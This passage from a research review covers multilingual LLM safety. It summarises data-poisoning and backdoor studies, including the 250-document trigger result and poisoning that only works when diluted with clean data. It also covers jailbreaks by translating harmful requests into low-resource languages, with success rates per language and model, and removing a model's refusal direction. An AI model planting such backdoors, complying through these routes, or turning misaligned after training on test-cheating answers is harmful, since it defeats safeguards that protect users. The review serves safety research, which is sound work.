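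The paper suggests that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that has little training data and is used mainly in one country. Casino operators clearly meet the first two conditions in Indonesian. They may meet all three in Khmer and Azerbaijani, where betting phrases are among the most common in the corpora.

For languages other than Chinese, the evidence is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models about 37 countries, in English and in a language spoken mainly in that country. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. The sample includes languages with relatively little text, such as Turkmen, but all 37 are national languages, and the team excluded languages that the models wrote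 badly.

### Poison and the 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied text written to make a language model misbehave, unlike the text in the experiments described so far. They used this deliberate poisoning to plant backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a particular trigger phrase appears. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

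The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The larger models were also trained on far more clean text. If the extra clean text protected a model, the same number of poisoned documents should have had less effect on the larger ones.

The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but failed with 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. One likely reason larger models did not require more poisoned documents is that they learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra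 clean text.

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The team resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B with different proportions of poisoned examples, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

In the third experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data rather than web text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference to the attack's success. Results with GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

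This result does not show that 250 web pages can disable a commercial model's refusals. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and describes earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents.

These experiments involve English and German. The German backdoor changes only the language of the output, so it doesn't show whether poisoned Javanese text would also affect how a model responds to a request in Indonesian. A trigger made of the same tokens in both languages would probably carry over, judging by how the effect of the Chinese articles spread. The harder case is a behaviour that the model learned only from Javanese examples and would have to produce in Indonesian.

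### Small corpora

The 250-document result suggests that a few hundred bad pages in a small language may affect a model even when the rest of its training data includes trillions of English tokens, since a model can learn from a tiny share of its data.

The same result also means that poisoning a small corpus takes no fewer pages than poisoning a large one. An attacker who had to control 0.1% of a corpus of 10,000 pages would need only ten pages. If the requirement is closer to 250, the attacker has to supply 2.5% of the corpus, which is enough to be visible. The table shows how visible the poisoned pages would be to someone who reads 100 pages at random.

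| Pages in the corpus | Share made up by 250 pages | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 0.0025% |

Someone who knows the language can easily find poison in a small corpus, but often no such person checks. The volunteers who audited 205 corpora could not read some of the languages, and automatic filters that search for unusual documents work badly when a quarter of the documents are bad.

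Ordinary spammers could easily plant 250 pages. Zagi and colleagues used a handful of search terms and found 346 hacked Indonesian pages. Up-sampling might reduce the number an attacker needs, because if a developer repeats 25 pages ten times each, the model trains on 250 copies. It is unclear whether copies work as well as different documents.

Casino pages are a poor match for the poisoned documents in these experiments, however. All 250 documents paired the same trigger with the same response. Casino pages advertise different brands in different words, and their writers have no reason to pair a trigger with a harmful answer. A gambling banner that follows the same menu text on hundreds of hacked pages is more similar, since a model could learn to continue that menu with gambling text. This would add unwanted text to the model's output, but it would not make the model less likely to refuse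 harmful requests.

### Poison that works only when diluted

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. The team instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the request mentioned Michael and never if it didn't. With Gemma 3 4B, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

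Longer training doesn't explain the change. The same 5,000 lists had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the largest mixture. When the model trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

The effect also appeared with other kinds of data. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

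| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names of birds | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a test | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

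The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the last is for a small image classifier. About 7% of the untrained model's answers were already misaligned, so cheating answers alone had no visible effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training prefers small weights, and this favours whichever feature is stronger. In an invented version, suppose the task is a feature of strength 3 with weight *a*, the trigger has strength 1 with weight *b*, and German corresponds to a total of 1. The weights must satisfy

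3*a* + *b* = 1

The smallest weights that do so are *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. A new question that mentions Michael but involves no list then scores only 0.1 for German. Clean lists add the condition 3*a* = 0, because they contain the task but no German. This forces *a* to be 0 and *b* to be 1, so mentioning Michael is enough for German even without a list.

This is consistent with the 250-document result. Although Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference, their models always trained on plenty of clean text alongside the poison, which already provided the contrast. Both teams also found that too few poisoned examples have no effect. In the bird experiment, 100 examples gave a rate of 7.7% with Gemma, while 600 gave 77.3%.

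A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data and sees nothing wrong may therefore be wrongly reassured. For the effect to occur, the clean examples need to resemble the poisoned ones; unrelated text did not produce it by itself. All the language experiments trained models further on small datasets after pretraining, in English with some German, Spanish and French, so the result may not carry over to web pages used in pretraining.

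### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained matched models with and without gambling or adult spam in a low-resource language, although a company could have done so without publishing the results. Even the Thai experiments by Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues did not isolate the effect of gambling text or test refusals.

The experiment need not take much computing time. Each of the models that Li and colleagues trained took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so testing six doses of spam with two runs each would take at most about 2,300 processor-hours. The main obstacle is the shortage of text in small languages. Training a model of that size took 20 billion tokens, while the *MC²* collection contains only 2.2 gigabytes of Tibetan. Researchers would have to mix the small language with a larger one, as developers do in practice.

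All the models would need the same tokenizer and safety training. Speakers of the small language would then have to judge the models' answers to harmful requests in that language and in English, to show whether the spam weakened refusals only in the small language. One group of models should be trained on the same amount of harmless extra text instead of spam, because the control posts in the Twitter experiment also weakened refusals.

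## Safety tests that compare languages

Many researchers have sent finished models the same harmful requests in several languages and compared how often the models helped in each language.

### Two tests from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench into 12 languages. They sent these to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it encouraged the harm or suggested at least one step towards it, and grouped useless answers, such as nonsense or a misreading of the request, separately. The table shows the percentages for eight of the languages and English.

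| Language | Harmful | Refused | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guaraní | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guaraní are low-resource languages, and Scottish Gaelic and Hmong are also minority languages. GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu, but it also refused less often. In Hmong and Guaraní, it often just named the language or translated the request into English. Excluding useless answers like these, 86% of its answers were harmful in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu and 49% in Scottish Gaelic.

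In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. In a pilot of 15 requests in 30 languages, ChatGPT gave harmful answers about 11% of the time in languages with a lot of web text and 55% of the time in those with little. For the main test, native speakers translated 315 requests into nine languages to create the MultiJail dataset. GPT-4 then classified English translations of the answers as safe, harmful or useless. The table shows the percentages of harmful and useless answers.

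| Language | ChatGPT: harmful | ChatGPT: useless | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | 7.9 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Korean | 9.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Thai | 18.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 28.3 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| Swahili | 7.9 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
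| Javanese | 8.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.3 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) as in high-resource ones (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). For ChatGPT, much of this difference came from Bengali. The rate of harmful answers averaged 8.3% for Swahili and Javanese, lower than the 11.3% average for Arabic, Korean and Thai.

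Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, and their results mostly agree for the languages they both tested. The rates were 13.3% and 12.7% for Bengali, and 2.7% and 3.5% for Chinese. For Thai, however, Yong and colleagues found twice the other team's rate.

Deng and colleagues also attached a popular English jailbreak text to each request. ChatGPT then gave harmful answers 72% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other languages. For GPT-4, the rates were 28% and 41%. The jailbreak text therefore mattered far more than the language. When the team translated the jailbreak text too, ChatGPT's average fell to 59%. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, perhaps because ChatGPT did not fully understand the instructions.

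### Success in any of several languages

The best-known figure from Yong and colleagues is 79%, which is much higher than the rate for any single language. It is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully in at least one of four low-resource languages. Such totals rise with the number of languages. If the languages have success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and succeed independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

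1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 5% of harmful requests get past a model in each of ten languages, and the results are independent, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, get past it in at least one language. In practice the results are not independent, because some requests are easier to get past a model in any language. If exactly the same requests succeeded in every language, the total would equal the rate for a single language, here 5%. Actual totals lie between these extremes.

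| Test | Highest single rate | Total if independent | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, GPT-4, four low-resource languages | 53% | 84% | 79% |
| Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT, nine languages | 28% | 63% | 45% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4, nine languages | 13% | 43% | 27% |

The totals apply to an attacker who translates each request into many languages and keeps the best answer, while the rate for Bengali alone applies to someone who just uses a chatbot in Bengali. A fair comparison would also allow several attempts in English, for instance with different wording.

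### Harmful, safe or useless

A few months later, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cast doubt on some of the early successes. The team tried to reproduce the Scottish Gaelic result and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Yong and colleagues had printed the beginning of an answer about explosives, but the complete answers in the new attempt contained nothing usable. Another original example of a harmful answer was an explanation in Zulu that a VPN helps people avoid government surveillance, which is ordinary advice in many countries.

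Souly, Lu and colleagues propose a score that depends on how useful an answer is:

(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*)/2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375. A test that only checks for refusals would count it as a complete success. The team compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for typical refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while the new score was off by 0.01.

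The same paper reports that jailbreaks that make models most willing to answer also tend to make them less capable. GPT-4o did worse on harmless exam questions when the researchers rewrote them using the same jailbreaks. Low-resource languages may have a similar effect, since models already perform worse in them.

Useless answers can also make a model look safer than it is. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of the Bengali requests, far fewer than GPT-4. But 40.6% of its answers were useless, so it may not have understood many of the requests. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* puts confused answers in a separate category. Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, gave confused answers to about 30% of harmful requests in mixed languages. On a test with only two categories, the model would have scored 96% safe. If that figure includes all the confused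 answers, only about 66% of its answers were properly safe.

### Plain translation and newer commercial models

By 2025 the gaps between languages were much smaller in some commercial models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of requests in English, Spanish and Telugu, 5.5% in Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and 8.0% in Bengali. These rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests per language. The difference between English and Bengali would then be eight answers, which could be due to chance.

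Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They translated the MultiJail requests with Google Translate, translated them back, and kept only the 47 that stayed closest to the original English. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model gave harmful answers least often in English. Overall, the differences in harmful answers between languages could be chance (p = 0.089), but 47 requests are too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points. Language clearly affected how often the models gave unrelated or nonsensical answers.

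Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer works well, and contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023. But that rate is for requests with an English jailbreak text attached. ChatGPT's rate for plain Swahili requests was 7.9%, so translation into Swahili alone already worked poorly on these requests. The decline is more convincing for Zulu. GPT-4 answered harmfully 53% of the time in 2023, and GPT-4o did so less than 10% of the time in the newer test, though the two tests used different requests and selected translations differently.

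The largest test of commercial models covers GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent every MultiJail request ten times to each of 61 configurations (a model with a particular randomness setting) and collected 1.9 million answers. This is a different Zhang team from the one that studied polluted tokens. The table gives the range of unsafe answers within each model family, averaged over English and the nine other languages.

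| Family | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3% to 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% to 3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2% to 6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5% to 11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3% to 28.1% |

English was the least safe language overall. It had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok's configurations gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Many GPT configurations showed the more familiar pattern, with the highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

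The 22 of 61 configurations in which English was the least safe language probably cover only about six models, because the team tested most models at four settings. The result also depends partly on the requests used. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues used another dataset, XSafety, English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, out of 53, but that group no longer included eight of the Grok configurations and now included eight more GPT configurations.

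The team checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali or Swahili simply because it misunderstood the requests. Only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed a failure to understand. After the team corrected for these, Grok's rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in each low-resource language.

Average rates can hide requests that are a problem in only one language. To find them, the team used a method from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. The probability of a safe answer is

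*σ*(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. The terms have these meanings:

- *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* adjusts it for the language.
- *β* is the difficulty of handling the request safely in English.
- *γ* is the general difficulty of the language.
- *τ* is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.
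- *α* describes how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

If *α* is 1, *θ* is 3 and everything else is 0, the model answers safely 95% of the time. With a *τ* of 2 for one request in Javanese, it answers that request safely 73% of the time, even if it is as safe in Javanese as in English on average.

By this measure, 44% of the requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more when the team repeated a request, so testing each request only once can easily miss a harmful answer.

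### Conversations over several turns

A person who wants harmful help can spread a request over several messages, each of which looks fairly harmless. Marx and Dunaiski tested this with 55 English conversations and their translations, which they sent message by message. The conversations succeeded far more often than single requests. Depending on the model, success rates ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. The conversations came from a collection of successful jailbreaks, which partly explains the high rates in English.

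Xhosa and Zulu had lower success rates but more unrelated and nonsensical answers, so Marx and Dunaiski suspected that the translations were at fault. They had native speakers correct the machine-translated opening messages and continue the conversations themselves. The table compares the average success rates.

| Language | Fixed messages, machine translation | Human testers | Difference in points |
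|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski take the higher attack success rates in Zulu and Xhosa as confirmation that poor translation had made the attacks less effective. But the rate rose even more in English, where no translation was needed. The human testers could adapt to the model's answers instead of sending fixed messages, and this alone might explain the gains in Zulu and Xhosa. Individual skill also mattered a lot. The three Zulu testers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, and only one person tested Swahili.

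Some other evidence suggests that translation quality matters. Languages with better machine translations had higher success rates, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, although these figures probably come from averages for a handful of languages. Afrikaans is also closely related to English and Dutch, so models may understand it better for reasons unrelated to Google Translate.

### Small open models

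The gaps between languages are still large in smaller models that anyone can download. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) used Google Translate to translate 385 harmful requests from AdvBench into 17 languages and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With plain translation, the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was about 8% in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and close to 80% in the five languages with the least text: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. In those five languages, Qwen2.5 7B averaged about 55% and Aya Expanse 8B about 35%.

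Swahili's rates stood out, at 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya, although Ifebi and colleagues place it in a group of languages with more training text. Hindi is in the same group, but Llama's rate for Hindi was only 15%.

Besides plain translation, the benchmark includes three other ways of changing the text, such as mixing languages or changing the script, and the ranking of languages depends on the method used. In Korean, plain translation succeeded against Aya 14% of the time, but changing the script raised the rate to 98%. The same kind of change reduced the rate for Yoruba to zero. Ifebi and colleagues describe such low rates as more robust rejection, but a model may also decline to answer because it cannot read the text.

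These rates count any answer that is coherent and not a refusal, whether or not it would help anyone do harm. The coherence check looked only at the answer's language, its characters and whether it was at least 20 characters long. Almost every answer passed, even in Guaraní, where about two thirds of GPT-4's answers had been useless in 2023. The models tested here are much smaller and are unlikely to have written sensible Guaraní almost every time, so some of the "successes" are probably nonsense. The difference between 8% and 80% seems too large for nonsense answers to explain fully, but the true rate of useful harmful answers could be much lower than 80%.

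Machine translation can distort the results in both directions. Translating the requests into Hindi, back into English and into Hindi again raised Llama's rate from 15% to 48%. The extra steps may have made dangerous requests harder to recognise. They may also have made some requests harmless, and answering those is not a failure. The choice of translator made little difference in the 2023 tests of ChatGPT, where the average rate was 11.2% with machine translation and 10.2% with translation by native speakers.

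### Could the judges read the answers?

Most of these tests relied on English translations of the answers, as the table shows.

| Test | Translator of the requests | Judge | Text the judge read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Google Translate | People | English translation |
| Deng and colleagues | Native speakers | GPT-4 | English translation |
| Marx and Dunaiski, fixed messages | Google Translate | People | English translation |
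| Marx and Dunaiski, human testers | Native speakers | The testers themselves | Original |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Google Translate | WildGuard, a safety classifier | English translation |
| Zhang, Patel and colleagues | Native speakers (MultiJail) | GPT-5.2 | Apparently the original |

Deng and colleagues argue that judging whether an answer is safe doesn't require a good translation. That seems right for a plain refusal, but it is less true of a long answer with one wrong step. A poor translation can make working instructions look like nonsense, and a fluent translation can hide that the original was nonsense.

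*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) suggests that the risk is greatest for the smallest languages. The paper tested how well models preserve a text when they translate it through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with high-resource languages and 75.4 with low-resource African and South American ones. Qwen3.5-397B, the next-best model on the low-resource languages, scored 43.7 on them. Errors add up over several translations, so a single translation would be better than these scores suggest. Still, a model that translates a language this badly is probably a poor judge of answers written in it.

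Checks on the automated judges are weakest for the same languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of two people on 300 answers, 30 per language, and found 93% to 97% agreement on whether an answer was safe. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but the checks in Swahili and Javanese used Google Translate. The team that tested GPT-4o on HarmBench was still looking for a Swahili speaker when it released its paper. Ifebi and colleagues report 100% agreement between WildGuard and people on a sample of unstated size. If those people read the English translations, they could not have noticed translation errors.

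Such errors matter more now that the gaps between languages are small. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of the safe English answers as harmful but 4% of the safe Swahili ones, a model that is equally safe in both languages will appear about three percentage points less safe in Swahili.

Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations of MultiJail requests into Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible, and found notable faults in another 66. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Some requests were harmless even in English, such as one asking how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, the extra difficulty of a request in a particular language, but the worst translations caused some of the most extreme values.

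### Gaps in the newest models

All of these tests predate GPT-6, and tests of the most recent models often cover few languages. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but compares only US English with Mexican Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant model, though results depended more on the request than on the model. Human raters agreed with each other about equally often in both languages (71% and 74%), so inconsistent rating is unlikely to explain the differences between the languages.

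For plain requests in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, the remaining gaps with English in commercial models seem to be a few percentage points, and some models do worse in English. There is much less evidence for Zulu and Xhosa, and none of the newer tests gives rates for commercial models in Yoruba, Guaraní or Hmong. The amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to the risk. *LinguaSafe* (2025), a benchmark in 12 languages, also found that results vary considerably between languages with similar resources.

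None of these tests measured contamination, and their results only loosely match what is known about it. In 2023, ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers was highest in Bengali, although the readers who checked HPLT's Bengali sample found no unnatural documents. The second-highest rate was in Thai, a language with a lot of gambling text on hacked websites. Chinese has the best-documented spam problem, yet ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 2% to 4% of the Chinese requests. Developers probably do more safety training in Chinese than in Bengali, which could hide any harm from the spam.

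## Studies of why refusals weaken in some languages

Four explanations could account for the gaps between languages, and each predicts different results.

| Explanation | Sign to look for in the model | Remedy that should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety training in the language | It recognises harm but doesn't refuse | Good examples of refusals in the language |
| Poor understanding of the language | It doesn't recognise harm, and its answers are often useless | More clean text in the language |
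| Contaminated pretraining | Harmful or commercial text seems a likely continuation, even before safety training | The same amount of clean text, without the spam |
| Badly learned tokens | It recognises harm in one spelling of a request but not in another | A different way of splitting the same text |

Models usually understand a language poorly because they have read too little of it. Contamination with text in the wrong language mostly adds to this problem. If only 5% of the text labelled as Oromo is Oromo, for example, the model learns very little Oromo. Bad text in the right language needs a separate explanation, because it adds to what the model reads in that language, as gambling pages in correct Indonesian do.

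A model that understands a language only roughly may give harmful answers in it, as well as useless ones. A pretrained model answers by default, and to refuse, it has to detect a problem with the request. If its understanding of the language is poor, it may follow a request without detecting the harm.

### Safety training in ten languages

Most published safety research concerns English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap in safety research between English and other languages, including some with plenty of text. Companies' private training data may be more balanced than the published research.

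In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding safety training would close the gap between languages, as it should if a lack of such training were the whole problem. (A different Shen team built DCAD-2000.) They translated a set of safety examples into five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu), then trained Llama 2 7B on all ten together.

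The table shows the percentage of answers that were relevant to the request, and the percentage of those relevant answers that were harmful.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Trained on example answers | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
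| Then trained with a reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before safety training, high-resource and low-resource languages differed by only three points. This counts against the idea that contaminated pretraining makes harmful continuations much more likely in low-resource languages, although the model's answers at that stage were mostly irrelevant in both groups. The gap widened during safety training, which removed 20 points in high-resource languages and about 10 in low-resource ones.

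A reward model scores answers so that training can favour the better ones, which makes it a kind of safety classifier. The reward model in this experiment picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. It had trained on examples in every language, so training a classifier on a language does not guarantee that it works in that language. Training with this reward model also undid some of the earlier improvement in both groups of languages.

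The team also trained models on one language at a time, which shows the effect on languages left out of the training. Training on examples in a high-resource language reduced harmful answers only in high-resource languages, while training on examples in a low-resource language did not reduce them in either group.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, which included too little text in these languages. They inferred this without varying the amount of pretraining text. Their training examples were balanced across languages in quantity but probably not in quality, because a fairly small translation model produced all of them. If the Kamba translations were poor, that alone may have limited what the model learned from them.

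The result for Meta's chat version also suggests that safety training can do more, since it cut harmful answers in low-resource languages by 23 points, more than twice as much as training on translated examples in those languages. Meta has not said which languages its safety data covered, but the data seems unlikely to have included much Kamba. A large amount of good training in other languages apparently helped more than a small amount of translated training in the language itself.

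Another experiment tested pretraining directly by giving the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. Its rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower than ordinary Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra text seems to help a little, but low-resource languages should have improved more if scarce training text explained the gap.

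Even if pretraining is the bottleneck, the experiment doesn't show whether the problem is too little text or contaminated text. Low-resource languages tend to have both less text and a larger share of text in the wrong language, and nobody measured either in Llama 2's training data. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the paper that introduced the XSafety requests, leaves the same question open. It found that Llama 2's chat version was less safe than the chat model Vicuna in English but safer in other languages, and attributed this to Llama 2's stronger pretrained model. That model could have been stronger because it was trained on more text or on cleaner text, and the two chat models also had different later training.

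Irrelevant answers complicate all these comparisons. Multiplying the two percentages for Meta's chat version suggests that about 32% of all its answers in high-resource languages were both relevant and harmful, compared with about 21% in low-resource ones. When its answers were relevant, the model was worse at refusing in low-resource languages, but far fewer of its answers in those languages were relevant.

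GPT-4 performed better on comprehension in another test by the same team, giving relevant answers 65% to 82% of the time in nine low-resource languages, including Māori and Armenian, and at least 98% of the time in nine high-resource ones. Misunderstanding and weak refusals thus appear in the same languages, as the scarcity explanation predicts. Later training can also make answers more confused. Cohere Labs found that versions of Tiny Aya fine-tuned on English gave confused answers to 44% to 45% of harmful requests, up from about 30% for the original model.

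### Refusal as a direction

To see whether a model recognises harm before it answers, researchers look at its internal state. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, averaged these lists over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

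*r* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

If *r* is scaled to length 1 and *x* is the model's state for a new request, the projection *r* · *x* measures how far the state points towards refusal. In an invented example where each vector has two numbers, *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses when the projection is above 5.

| Request | State | Projection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | (5, 5) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0 | Refuses |
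| The same, in another language | (6, 1) | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.4 | Answers |

The second state is nearly as long as the first, so the model has plenty of information about the request, but too little of the state points in the direction that triggers a refusal.

To check that the direction really controls refusals, researchers subtract the projection from the model's state:

*x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

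The new state has a projection of zero onto *r*, so if this direction matters for refusal, the model should stop refusing. Adding *r* should make it start refusing.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing a model's refusal direction in 14 languages, from English and Arabic to Thai and Yoruba. Removing the direction calculated from English requests made models comply with most harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well. The models therefore seem to use much the same mechanism to refuse in all these languages, without needing to learn refusal separately for each one.

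Adding the direction restored refusals almost completely in most languages, but Yoruba was the exception. With Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

If the mechanism is shared, the weakness must come from how the model represents the requests. The team found that harmful and harmless requests form clearly separate groups in English but overlap more in other languages. They also found that the harmful requests a model answered lay between the two groups. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as the groups become tighter and further apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

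But Yoruba scored 0.32 in the same model, higher than German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 4% in German. The team explains that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group in the wrong place. So knowing how well the groups are separated isn't enough to predict whether a model will refuse.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that experiment. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated it on Qwen2.5 14B with three more low-resource languages: Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian. Bashkir is a minority language in Russia, and Tajik is the national language of Tajikistan. Belarusian is an official language of Belarus, but most people there use Russian in daily life.

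The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after removal of a direction calculated from each language. Nonsense answers count as compliance, so the figures for Bashkir and Tajik don't measure how often the model gave real help.

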